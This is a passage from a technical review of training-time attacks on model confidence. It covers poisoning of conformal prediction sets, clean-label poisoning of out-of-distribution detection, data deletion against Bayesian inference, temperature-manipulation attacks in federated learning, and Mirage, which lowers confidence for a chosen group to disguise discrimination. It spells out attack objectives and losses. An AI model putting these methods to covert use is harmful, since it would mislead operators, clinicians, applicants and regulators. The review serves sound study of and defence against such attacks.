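Two research groups have published attacks on model confidence that change only the training data and need no trigger. One changes the size of conformal prediction sets for chosen inputs, and the other makes a model confident about a chosen out-of-distribution input that it would otherwise reject.

### Poisoning conformal prediction

In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) attack the sets of labels that a conformal predictor returns. The attacker picks target test inputs and aims to enlarge their sets (an underconfidence attack) or shrink them (an overconfidence attack) while the model still labels the inputs correctly.

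The main version assumes an attacker who does not know the model's parameters, its training procedure or the developer's existing data, and who cannot alter inputs at test time. The attacker can only plant a limited number of altered examples where the developer will collect them. To substitute for the hidden data and model, the attacker needs a separate dataset from the same distribution and a model trained on it. Li and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker who sees the training data and the network's architecture.

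Finding good poisons is a two-level problem. The inner level trains a model on the poisons and the clean data together. The outer level looks for the poisons that make this trained model score highest on the attacker's objective, which for larger sets is

$$\sum_{v}\Bigl(|C(x_v)|+\mathbf 1[\hat y(x_v)=y_v]+\mathbf 1[y_v\in C(x_v)]\Bigr).$$

Here $x_v$ is a target, $y_v$ its true label and $C(x_v)$ its prediction set. Each $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a large set, the second rewards a correct prediction, and the third rewards a set that contains the true label.

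All three terms have the same weight, so the objective favors correct labels but doesn't guarantee them. Losing the correct prediction on a target worsens the objective by 1, but an attacker could more than offset that by adding two more labels to the target's set. The third term adds little when the sets use the basic score, $1-p_k$, because any non-empty set then contains the most probable label, which is the true label when the prediction is correct.

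The size of a prediction set and the number of correct predictions change in whole steps, so they give a gradient-based search no useful gradient. Li and colleagues therefore substitute smoother penalties. One applies when a label that the attacker wants in the set has a lower plausibility score for the target than the true labels have for the calibration examples. The other applies until the true label's score exceeds every other label's score by a fixed margin.

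The inner level is the expensive part, because an exact test of each candidate batch of poisons would mean training a network on it. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, avoid this by estimating how an already trained model's parameters $\theta^*$ would move if poisons replaced some clean examples:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\theta^*-H^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{poisons}}\nabla\ell-\sum_{\text{replaced}}\nabla\ell\Bigr).$$

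Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the training loss on one example, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. A first-order version needs less computation because it replaces $H^{-1}$ with a small constant. The attacker then looks for poisons whose estimated effect on the parameters helps the attack. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and the formula with $H$ assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. The attacker therefore has to test the poisons on newly trained networks.

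### What the conformal attack achieved

Li and colleagues ran that test on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They used four common network designs, set aside 10% of the data for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255. The researchers tried each batch of poisons on eight newly initialised networks and repeated every experiment ten times.

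On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% of the training data, roughly 900 to 1,000 images, cut the size of the targets' prediction sets by 48% under the basic score, from 2.0 labels to about 1.04. This was nearly the largest reduction possible, since the attacker wanted to leave one label in each set. Under RAPS, a scoring rule that penalises long lists of labels, the sets shrank from 2.84 labels to about 1.31. The attack was about as effective against RSCP, a rule designed to withstand test-time attacks, and cut set size by 49%. Three existing poisoning defences weakened the attack but did not stop it. On Tiny-ImageNet, the underconfidence version enlarged sets far more than random noise did.

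The table compares three ways of computing the poisons for CIFAR-10 under the basic score. MetaPoison is an earlier method designed to cause misclassification.

| Training data poisoned | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% smaller sets, 13 minutes | 38%, 96 minutes | 31%, 233 minutes |
| 1% | 39%, 15 minutes | 40%, 180 minutes | 36%, 300 minutes |
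| 2% | 46%, 19 minutes | 48%, 369 minutes | 38%, 495 minutes |

The first-order estimate is far faster than the second-order one and almost as effective. Its advantage over MetaPoison in set size is less certain, because the gap is never much more than one standard error.

The abstract also claims that the attack manipulates uncertainty better than ordinary poisoning, which aims to make the model predict wrong labels. The published comparisons support this only weakly. They use MetaPoison as another way to optimise the poisons, so its results do not show how an ordinary label-changing attack would affect the sets. The other comparisons are with images altered by random noise.

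Those random-noise results also make the attack's contribution harder to judge. Li and colleagues report the noise baselines as "below 0.32", so random noise alone may have produced a reduction of almost a third. The choice of targets could explain part of that. A CIFAR-10 classifier with more than 90% accuracy can reach 90% coverage with about one label per image, so targets with two labels were probably among the harder images. If one model trained on clean data happened to have unusually low confidence on them, a second such model would tend to have higher confidence without any attack. Retraining on clean data and measuring the same targets would separate this effect from the poisoning.

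Success probably also varies from target to target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) studies attacks that change predicted labels and finds that some test inputs are much harder to poison than others. A measure that tracked the model's predictions throughout training helped identify these inputs, especially when the attacker could add few poisons, although it was not consistently reliable on Tiny-ImageNet. The finished model's confidence in the true label did not help. Averaging results over targets may therefore hide some on which an attack on confidence would fail.

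For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues plot how often the poisoned and honest models assign the same labels, and describe the agreement as high. They do not say whether they measured it on the targets or on the whole test set. This matters because an attack could keep the targets' labels while changing those of other test examples.

The overconfidence attack also does no direct harm to a target that the model labels correctly, because the prediction set shrinks to the correct label. To mislead a clinician, an attacker would have to shrink the set for a patient whose predicted label is wrong, but the requirement of a correct label excludes such patients. The experiment is better evidence that poisons can control the reported uncertainty than that they cause bad decisions.

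### Why average coverage hides the attack

These results come from split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold $\hat q$ on held-out examples. Its coverage guarantee holds for any fixed model, including a poisoned one. The operator computes $\hat q$ from the poisoned model's own scores, which brings average coverage back to about 90%. An attacker who can change only the training part of the data therefore needs no extra step to make average coverage look normal.

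If the developer split the data after collecting the poisons, some would end up in the calibration part. At a rate of 2%, they could change average coverage only slightly. The threshold would cover $(0.90-0.02)/0.98$, or 89.8%, of clean cases if all the poisons had very low scores, and $0.90/0.98$, or 91.8%, if all had very high scores. A larger share could change coverage more, and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* proposes certified sets for attackers who tamper with both the training and calibration parts.

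Average coverage of 90% does not guarantee 90% coverage for every group of patients. Suppose a hospital uses conformal sets for 1,000 referrals, 40 of them from patients with a rare condition. With a model trained on clean data, the sets contain the true label for 36 of the 40 and for 864 of the other 960. After poisoning, the model gives the true label a low probability for the 40, and only 16 of their sets contain it. Similar patients in the calibration data now have high values of $1-p_y$, which raises $\hat q$, so the other patients' sets grow slightly and contain the true label in 884 cases. Total coverage is still 900 out of 1,000, but coverage for patients with the rare condition has fallen from 90% to 40%.

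Coverage is even less informative about underconfidence. If the attacker makes the system return all three labels for five patients who previously got only the correct one, their sets still contain the correct label, so coverage doesn't change. Those sets are now useless to the patients' clinicians, but the mean set size across the hospital rises by only 0.01 labels.

Full conformal prediction does not set aside data for calibration. For each possible label, the system adds the new case to the data with that label, refits the model and checks whether the case looks unusual beside the other examples. Those examples include the poisoned images, which break the assumption that all the data come from one source, so a check of coverage might expose them. Li and colleagues address this by using a transfer-learning setting, where the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model that the attacker also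 knows. The abstract reports success against both split and full conformal prediction, but the conference paper gives figures only for split conformal prediction. It leaves the results for full conformal prediction and for unequal coverage of subgroups to a longer version of the paper.

### False confidence about an unfamiliar input

*Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) attacks a model's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The attacker chooses one out-of-distribution input that the model would normally reject because of low confidence. Poisoned training examples create a false high-confidence region around that input, so the model accepts it unaltered at test time. Every poisoned example has its correct label, so a person checking the labels would find no mistakes. According to the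 abstract, the model's overall performance does not suffer.

The theory of label frequencies helps explain why such an attack might need few poisoned examples. Among familiar inputs, poisoned examples have to outweigh the existing ones, but there may be no training examples around an OOD input, so a few poisons could determine what the model learns there. The poisons don't have to look like the target to a person. In earlier clean-label attacks, researchers altered correctly labelled images so that the network's internal representation of them was close to its representation of the target.

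Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on several image datasets and on a detector of COVID-19 misinformation. In their abstract, they call leading uncertainty methods "extremely vulnerable" but do not name the methods or give success rates or the number of poisoned examples. In the misinformation test, a successful attack would presumably make the detector confidently classify an unfamiliar claim that it should have left to a person.

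*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, tests a test-time attack on four uncertainty estimation methods. Deep Ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. DUQ measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, and DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a statistical model that grows less certain away from its training data. The researchers trained some models on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, and trained others on everyday objects and tested them on house numbers. Small changes to the unfamiliar images made all four methods overconfident. The attack needed full access to the model and a new alteration for every image. However, it could be aimed at any unfamiliar image, while Zeng and colleagues' poisons affect only the chosen target.

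Other poisons degrade the detection of unfamiliar inputs only when a trigger is present, as in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024).

### Deleting and repeating genuine data

An attacker may not need to fabricate data. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who can only remove or duplicate real observations. The victim is a statistician using Bayesian inference, which combines prior beliefs with data to produce a posterior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. A wider posterior means more uncertainty.

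The attacker gives each observation a whole-number weight, where 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it. The attacker tries to bring the resulting posterior as close as possible to a chosen target within a fixed number of changes. In a trial of microcredit among 16,560 Mexican businesses, the estimated effect on profit from the unaltered data was −4.71, with a 95% credible interval that included zero. Twenty changes, affecting 0.12% of the data, moved the estimate to 6.28 and the interval to between 0.02 and 12.43.

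The attack by Carreau and colleagues changed the answer itself, which makes it closer to ordinary poisoning. In a simulated regression, they chose a target posterior that moved one estimate and kept the original uncertainty. The same method can also target the uncertainty, and a supplement to their paper reports such attacks.

For example, suppose an analyst estimates the mean of measurements that follow a bell curve. Deleting the most extreme 2.5% at each end leaves the estimate roughly unchanged but narrows the interval around it by about 11%. Duplicating every measurement narrows the interval by 29%. Carreau and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is an imperfect defence, since real datasets contain genuine duplicates, and that deletions are far harder to detect.

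The attacker must know the statistical model and the whole dataset and be able to delete data from it, which is more access than someone who only contributes examples would have. The experiments use models with a few interpretable parameters, so they do not show that the method would work on a deep classifier.

### Soft labels and dishonest annotators

Some developers train on soft labels, which give a probability for every class instead of a single class. An attacker who can edit these labels has a very direct way to change a model's confidence. If the attacker mixes a share of the uniform distribution into each label, an ideal learner's confidence falls just as it does under uniform label noise, but no label has to give a wrong class the highest probability. With ten classes and a share of 20%, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.78. Engineers deliberately do something similar, called label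 smoothing, to help models generalise.

Published poisoning research seems to have used soft labels to cause misclassification, rather than to distort confidence alone. In *Partner in Crime* (2024), an attacker in federated learning gives misleading soft labels to classes that lie between two others, to move the boundary between those two.

Research on dishonest annotators also focuses on protecting the final labels. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows hostile annotators to answer in any way, and aims to identify them and limit their damage to those labels. It assumes that honest annotators do better than chance and number more than $K^2$ for $K$ labels, which means at least ten for three labels. An annotator attacking confidence could, for instance, always vote for the likely majority label on doubtful cases, which would hide the disagreement that should keep the model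 unsure. A detector that looks for annotators who corrupt labels might rate this one as unusually reliable. No published study appears to have tested how such an attack affects calibration.

### Shifting confidence on every input

The attacks by Li and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues give an attacker some control over the model's output on chosen inputs. Neither is designed to shift calibration across all inputs, and no published attack appears to have done this by changing only the training data while preserving accuracy. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on accidental label errors.

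In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses among named options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced some of these labels with wrong ones, then tested the fine-tuned model on 1,065 examples whose labels they had not changed.

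| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE | Predictions that differ from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 7.0% | −6.6% | 9.5% (between two clean runs) |
| 10% replaced at random | 86.7% | 6.4% | +4.6% | 8.1% |
| 20% replaced at random | 83.5% | 13.1% | +12.3% | 10.9% |
| 40% replaced at random | 78.1% | 24.4% | +24.3% | 17.7% |
| 20% replaced by the most easily confused label | 79.4% | 8.9% | +7.2% | 13.9% |

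With 10% of labels replaced, mean confidence fell from 93.5% to 82.1%, and the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Accuracy hardly changed, with 3.7% of predictions going from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. Two clean runs with different random seeds disagreed even more often. Ordinary ECE improved slightly because the new underconfidence was a little smaller than the original overconfidence. A developer who monitored accuracy, ECE and agreement with an earlier model would have missed the change, but signed ECE would have revealed it.

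The replacements were not made with intent to attack, but a deliberate attacker could have made the same ones. A more serious limitation is that each noisy result comes from only one training run. At 10% noise, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, so accuracy may have fallen slightly. At 20% noise, it clearly fell. The effect also depends on the model. A simple linear classifier trained on the same data lost about three points of accuracy at 10% noise.

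Laya's training software also fits a temperature on a slice of the training data, and that slice contained the same share of wrong labels. Khan and Misri cannot separate the effect of the fitted temperature from what the network learned. The distinction is unimportant to an attacker, since both effects follow from the data, but it matters a great deal to a developer because fitting the temperature on clean labels might undo much of the shift.

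*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) proves that a simple linear classifier becomes underconfident when its training labels are noisier than the test labels, and explains why a large network may not. Once such a network fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones, further training pushes its confidence towards 100%. The underconfidence from noisy labels therefore depends on training stopping earlier. Laya's training made only four passes through its data, but an attacker who controls only the data cannot decide when the developer stops.

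## Experiments in which the attacker controls the training process

An attacker who runs some or all of the training can choose the loss function and the stopping point as well as the data. Two attacks use this control to change a model's confidence while keeping its accuracy almost constant. In the first, dishonest participants in joint training make the shared model overconfident or underconfident on inputs in general. In the second, a model's owner lowers its confidence for one chosen group as an excuse to refuse them service.

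### Training at the wrong temperature

Federated learning trains one model on data that never leave the devices or institutions that hold them. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants. Each participant trains it briefly on private data and returns the updated parameters, which the server averages into a new shared model. A group of hospitals could build a referral classifier this way without pooling patient records. The server receives only the parameters, so it cannot check how a participant trained.

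Lee and colleagues consider an attacker who controls training on fewer than half of the participating devices and has no influence over the server or the honest participants. The malicious devices can use genuine examples with correct labels, so inspecting their data would reveal nothing wrong. They change the softmax temperature $\tau$ during training. Users later run the model at the normal temperature of 1, and the mismatch distorts its confidence.

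Raising the temperature during training increases a model's confidence, although raising it after training lowers it. A device that trains at $\tau=3$ divides every logit by three before computing the loss. This lowers the confidence used in the loss, so training produces larger logits to compensate. A user who runs the model without dividing by three then gets inflated confidence. Training at a temperature below 1 raises the confidence used in the loss, so the logits stay small and the model's confidence at normal temperature is too low.

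An ideal learner shows the size of the effect. Suppose again that the model cannot tell apart the inputs in some region, where a share $\pi_k$ of the training examples carry label $k$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities computed during training equal these shares:

$$\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}=\pi_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z_k=\tau\log\pi_k+\text{constant}.$$

At a temperature of 1, these logits give

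$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{\pi_k^{\,\tau}}{\sum_j\pi_j^{\,\tau}}.$$

The deployed probabilities are therefore proportional to the true ones raised to the power $\tau$. With two labels and a true probability of 0.8, training at $\tau=3$ gives $0.8^3/(0.8^3+0.2^3)$, or 0.985, and training at $\tau=0.5$ gives 0.667. The most frequent label still has the highest probability at any positive $\tau$, so the ideal learner's predictions don't change.

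### How honest participants dilute the attack

These figures assume that every participant trains at the wrong temperature. A simplified calculation shows what happens when only a share $a$ of them do. For a region with two labels, let $\pi$ be the frequency of the commoner label, $p$ the probability that the shared model gives it at temperature 1, and $q$ the probability it gives at temperature $\tau$. Honest participants push $p$ towards $\pi$, and attackers push $q$ towards $\pi$. If all of them push equally hard, the model settles where

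$$(1-a)\,p+a\,q=\pi.$$

Lee and colleagues made 13 of 50 participants malicious in their main experiments, so $a=0.26$. A true probability of 0.8 then becomes about 0.855 at $\tau=3$ and 0.761 at $\tau=0.5$. Both distortions are much smaller than in the ideal case.

The equation also implies a limit on how far attackers can lower confidence. Since $q$ cannot exceed 1, $p$ cannot fall below $(\pi-a)/(1-a)$, however low they set the temperature. For a true probability of 0.9, the minimum is 0.865. There is no similar limit on raising confidence at 0.9, and a high enough temperature could bring the model close to certainty. An attacker who controls a quarter of the participants should therefore find it easier to inflate high confidence scores than to deflate them.

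The ideal learner's confidence depends on how often labels disagree in a region, but a large network that trains for long enough can fit each example separately. Larger logits then keep reducing the loss at every temperature. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation of the distortion that does not rely on label disagreement. At a low temperature, the loss on an example soon becomes so small that its logits almost stop growing, while at a high temperature they keep growing for longer. If so, the distortion would depend on how long training lasts.

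### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The 50 participants held uneven mixtures of classes, as they would in practice. The server picked five of them at random in each of 100 rounds, so about one round in five included no attacker. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

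Each cell in the table gives accuracy, ECE and signed ECE, in per cent. Negative signed values mean overconfidence.

| Attackers' training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.40, 5.29, +5.28 | 68.27, 7.72, +7.72 | 35.41, 11.62, −2.93 |
| 0.5 | 91.46, 4.76, +4.75 | 68.61, 3.89, +3.81 | 35.74, 10.41, −10.41 |
| 1 (no attack) | 91.57, 3.11, +3.06 | 68.55, 1.56, −0.84 | 36.24, 15.59, −15.59 |
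| 2 | 91.46, 0.85, −0.56 | 68.63, 6.01, −6.00 | 37.20, 24.22, −24.22 |
| 5 | 91.09, 5.02, −5.01 | 67.63, 13.46, −13.43 | 37.57, 38.19, −38.18 |

The effect is largest on CIFAR-100. At $\tau=5$, ECE rises from 15.59% to 38.19%, while accuracy goes from 36.24% to 37.57%. Mean confidence, which equals accuracy minus signed ECE, therefore rises from about 52% to 76%. On CIFAR-10, the same attack raises mean confidence from 69% to 81%.

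The MNIST results fit the simplified calculation. Halving the temperature raises signed ECE by 1.7 points, and lowering it further to 0.2 adds only half a point. By contrast, raising the temperature from $\tau=2$ to $\tau=5$ lowers signed ECE from −0.56% to −5.01%.

A server that monitored accuracy would detect little sign of the attack, and the malicious updates resemble honest ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more in a CIFAR-10 test. Lee and colleagues also prove that training under attack converges in the usual way. Their proof approximates the malicious updates by honest ones, but the attack would have no effect if the two were identical. The theorem therefore helps explain why training looks normal, but not why confidence changes.

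Some predicted labels did change. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher than the baseline at all four temperatures above 1 and lower at all four below 1. At $\tau=5$ the difference was 1.33 points, so at least 1.33% of the predictions must have changed. The main results do not include a count of changed labels. In a separate comparison of CIFAR-10 models, accuracy varied more, from 61.1% at $\tau=0.2$ to 66.8% at $\tau=5$, and was 64.4% without the attack.

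### How many attackers, and how extreme a temperature

The distortion grows with the share of participants who are malicious. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues varied this share from 10% to 40%, and accuracy barely changed. Signed ECE already differed visibly from the honest model's at 10%, and at 40% it had shifted by about 18 or 19 percentage points in whichever direction the attackers chose.

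Controlling 10% of participants takes only one dishonest hospital in a consortium of ten. In a network of a million phones, the attacker must alter the training software on 100,000 of them, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge could require breaking the devices' built-in protections. They did not test shares below 10%, although an attacker in a large network would probably control less than that.

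On CIFAR-10, confidence rose steadily as the training temperature increased from $\tau=1/50$ to $\tau=50$, but accuracy began to drop noticeably at about $\tau=10$. At very high temperatures, the probabilities computed during training are almost equal for all labels, so each example gives the network little information about its class. An attacker who aims for extreme overconfidence therefore also lowers accuracy, which can reveal the attack.

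The attack does not depend on how evenly the data are spread across participants. Lee and colleagues varied the split from highly skewed to almost uniform, and high temperatures still moved signed ECE towards overconfidence and low ones towards underconfidence. The skewed splits produced less accurate and worse-calibrated models even without an attack.

### Weak models and accidental improvements

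The honest models in these experiments are poor. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 36%, far below the 88.1% of the ResNet that Obadinma, Zhu and Guo attacked at test time. Their calibration is also worse than usual, with an ECE of 15.59%, compared with the 5.2% that Rabanser reports for an unpoisoned ResNet-18 on the same dataset. Short training is part of the reason. Five participants each took five steps per round with 64 images per step, for a total of 160,000 images over 100 rounds, or about three passes through CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images.

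Low accuracy leaves more room for overconfidence, because mean confidence cannot exceed 100% and so a model's average overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. The attacked CIFAR-100 model, which errs on 62% of images, could be overconfident by up to 62 points, while a model with 88% accuracy could be overconfident by at most 12. Overconfidence therefore could not raise ECE to 38% in a model accurate enough for most practical uses, although a smaller shift might still push many errors past a confidence threshold. The experiments also don't show whether the effect would grow or fade if training continued until the models were competitive.

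In several settings, the attack improves calibration. The honest MNIST model is slightly underconfident, and training some participants at $\tau=2$ cancels most of that, reducing ECE from 3.11% to 0.85%. The honest CIFAR-100 model is overconfident, so an attack meant to make it underconfident must first remove that overconfidence. At $\tau=0.25$, ECE falls to 7.93%, about half its original value, and the model is still overconfident. At $\tau=0.2$, signed ECE averages −2.93%, with a spread of about 14 points across seeds.

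Lower confidence helps an attacker who wants to overload clinicians with referrals, even if calibration improves. At $\tau=0.25$, mean confidence on CIFAR-100 drops from 52% to about 44%, which would put more cases below a fixed referral threshold.

### Mirage: lowering confidence for one group

In Mirage, the attacker is the organisation that owns the model. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender whose rules require a long review or more documents when the model's confidence in an applicant's prediction is low, so that some applicants from a group the lender doesn't want give up. A regulator who counts outright rejections then sees fewer rejections.

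If the owner builds a falsely low confidence score into the model instead of just announcing one, the score will pass a check that the software really ran the declared model. Lemma 4.1 shows that suitable network weights exist, and Mirage finds them by ordinary training.

The owner first trains a model honestly and calibrates it with temperature scaling. A second round of training then uses a loss with two parts. For an example $x$ with true label $y$, and a targeted region $S$, the loss is

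$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\log p_y(x)&\text{if }x\notin S,\\[4pt]\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{t_k}&\text{if }x\in S.\end{cases}$$

Outside the region, this is standard cross-entropy. Inside it, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from a chosen target $t$. It is zero only when the two agree exactly. The target spreads most of the probability evenly over all $K$ labels and gives the true one a small bonus $\varepsilon$:

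$$t_k=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K}&\text{if }k=y,\\[8pt]\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For 20 classes and $\varepsilon=0.15$, each wrong class gets $0.85/20=0.0425$ and the true class gets $0.15+0.0425=0.1925$. The true class is more than four times as likely as any other, so the model should still predict it. But its confidence is only about 19%, low enough for almost any abstention rule to reject the prediction.

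The choice of $\varepsilon$ is a compromise. If the true label's lead is too small, some predictions will flip, because real outputs scatter around the target. If the lead is too large, the group's scores overlap with everyone else's, and the owner can no longer refuse the group without refusing many others. Rabanser and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well.

The target confidence also depends on the number of labels. With two labels, confidence can never fall below 50%, and the target is 60% at $\varepsilon=0.2$. A lender with a yes-or-no model therefore needs an abstention threshold above 60%, and would have to justify it if asked.

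### Results on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on synthetic points, two image datasets and two tabular datasets of personal data. In the table below, each arrow goes from the result for the model trained without Mirage to the result for the model trained with it. The formula gives the target confidence.

| Task | Targeted group and its share | Target confidence | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group | ECE |
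|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 3 classes | A rectangle within one class, 5.31% | 0.433 | 97.62% → 97.58% | 100% → 100% | 0.033 → 0.091 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 20 broad classes | Willows, 1.00% | 0.193 | 83.98% → 83.92% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 |
| UTKFace photographs, 12 age bands | White men, 22.92% | 0.221 | 56.91% → 56.98% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 |
| Credit, whether a borrower repays | Under-35s with a credit score below 600 who want a home improvement loan, 2.16% | 0.600 | 91.71% → 91.78% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 |
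| Adult, whether income exceeds $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs, 8.39% | 0.550 | 85.02% → 84.93% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 |

Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, and accuracy within the targeted group by at most 0.2. As in the federated experiments, the results do not include a count of changed predicted labels.

The separation between the targeted group and everyone else varied more across datasets. Rabanser and colleagues found that the two groups' confidence distributions overlapped by 0.02 for the synthetic points and 0.05 for the willows, but by 0.12 on Credit and 0.19 on Adult. The tabular tasks have only two labels, which leaves little room between the confidence of an artificially uncertain case and that of a genuinely uncertain one. On Adult, a threshold that refused most of the targeted group would also refuse some people outside it, which makes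 the discrimination less precise but may also make it easier to deny.

As expected, larger values of $\varepsilon$ weakened the attack. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the overlap on UTKFace reached 0.91, so the owner could barely distinguish the group by its scores. At $\varepsilon=0$, the target gave the true label no more probability than any other label, and overall accuracy on UTKFace fell from 56.9% to 42.3%, a drop that an ordinary accuracy audit would catch.

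Rabanser and colleagues also ran Mirage on other groups, including women and Asian people in UTKFace and applicants for loans above $20,000 in Credit. One variation of the target splits the remaining probability only among labels that could plausibly be confused with the true one, which would make the false doubt look more natural. Another variation, for models that predict a number together with a variance, widened the reported uncertainty on one chosen interval in a small synthetic test.

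### The unexplained rise in calibration error

ECE rose by 0.116 on CIFAR-100. If only the willows had changed, it could have risen by at most 0.02, twice the altered share of 1%. A more realistic estimate of the willows' own contribution is 0.007, which is 1% of the 73-point gap between their 92% accuracy and their target confidence of about 19%.

Rabanser and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they comment on a related test, in which the model remained slightly underconfident on evaluation data that excluded the targeted region. They suggest that inputs just outside the region also lose some confidence, because a neural network's outputs change smoothly across inputs. Their run without a lead for the true label offers some support for this spillover. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 1.55 points, and the willows account for only 0.86 of that, so other images must have lost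 accuracy too.

Spillover would have to be extensive to explain the rise in ECE. The confidence distributions overlap little, which suggests that confidence fell to the willows' level on few other images. It would therefore have had to shift moderately on many images, and measuring signed ECE outside the region would show whether it did. Extra training by itself is unlikely to have caused the rise, since the model trained with $\varepsilon=0.8$ had an ECE of only 0.068.

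Another possibility is that willows counted for about 16% of the evaluation instead of 1%, through different sampling or a different weighting of the bins. This would explain why the rise in ECE at $\varepsilon=0.15$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ is about 16% of the gap between the willows' accuracy and their target confidence. But this is only weak evidence, because the pattern fails at $\varepsilon=0.8$, where the rise is much smaller.

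The other four results stay within the bound, although on the synthetic points and on Credit the increase is two to three times the group's own estimated contribution. CIFAR-100 has the smallest region and the largest increase, so it would be the most encouraging result for an auditor hoping to find a small targeted group through ECE, but it is also the least reliable until someone reproduces it.

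### One shifts the scale, the other moves a group

The temperature scaling attack stretches or compresses the whole range of confidence. In the ideal case, dividing the deployed logits by $\tau$ restores the true probabilities. The ranking of cases changes little, so resetting the threshold would also undo much of the effect. When some participants are honest and others are malicious, there may be no single exact correction.

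Mirage does its damage by moving a group of mostly correct predictions to the bottom of the confidence ranking, among or below the cases on which the model is genuinely unsure. If the 100 willow images in the CIFAR-100 test set ranked last, an operator who deferred the least confident 1% of images would defer those 100, and about 92 of their predicted labels would be correct. Choosing a new threshold at the same coverage does not fix this, and neither does recalibration that preserves the ranking.

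The attackers also need different kinds of access. In the temperature attack, a malicious participant in federated learning sees only part of the training and competes with honest participants in every round. The attack affects confidence on all inputs because the altered temperature applies to every example on the malicious devices. Lee and colleagues leave attacks on single classes to future work. A model owner using Mirage controls all of the training and can target any group that a rule or a set of examples can define. Mirage only lowers confidence, whereas the temperature attack can raise or lower it.

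In federated learning, the victims are the server's operator and the honest participants, who wrongly believe that the model they receive is sound. In Mirage, the owner knows what the model does and deceives the applicants and the regulator.

### Whether Mirage counts as poisoning

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish Mirage from poisoning and backdoor attacks, which they argue usually aim to change predictions or degrade performance. They say Mirage keeps the correct labels but raises uncertainty in a chosen region, and that it works through the training objective and needs no poisoned data.

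Under the first argument, an attack counts as poisoning only if it has the same goals as earlier attacks. That would also exclude the attack by Li and colleagues on conformal prediction, even though it plants altered examples in somebody else's training data. Rabanser and colleagues themselves describe model poisoning and backdoors more broadly, as deliberate changes to a model's parameters or training data that cause malicious behaviour, and Mirage fits that description.

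The second argument is stronger, since Mirage leaves the examples and labels untouched. But changing the labels can have a similar effect to changing the loss. If the owner replaced the label of every willow with the soft label $t$ and trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the best-fitting probabilities would be the same. Someone limited to hard labels could try to imitate $t$ by giving about 81% of the willows false labels, spread evenly over the other 19 classes. That is 0.8% of all labels if willows make up 1% of the training data. An ideal learner that could recognise willows would end up with the same 19% confidence, though a real network might memorise the false labels or start to predict them.

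The best reason for keeping Mirage separate is that the attacker is the one training the model. Poisoning normally means corrupting a model against the wishes of whoever is training it. A bank that trains its own model to be evasive has not corrupted it from the bank's point of view. If a supplier did the same to a model it sold to the bank, the bank would be a victim in the usual sense, even though the mathematics would be the same.

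Training a model to be uncertain about chosen inputs is not necessarily malicious. In *Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition*, Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make image models as uncertain as possible about protected cases while preserving accuracy on all others. They want to stop people from using a model's predictions about incorrect personal data to harm someone. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so hiding its outputs is not enough, and the uncertainty has to be in the model itself. They report uncertainty at least three times stronger than before, with marginal losses of accuracy. Unlike Mirage, their method does not need to keep the correct label for the protected cases, since that label is what they want to conceal.

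Training at an unusual temperature also has legitimate uses. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that used it in federated learning to help models converge and generalise. A participant who used it for this purpose could accidentally distort the shared model's confidence, and would send the server much the same updates as an attacker would.

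## Experiments with hidden triggers

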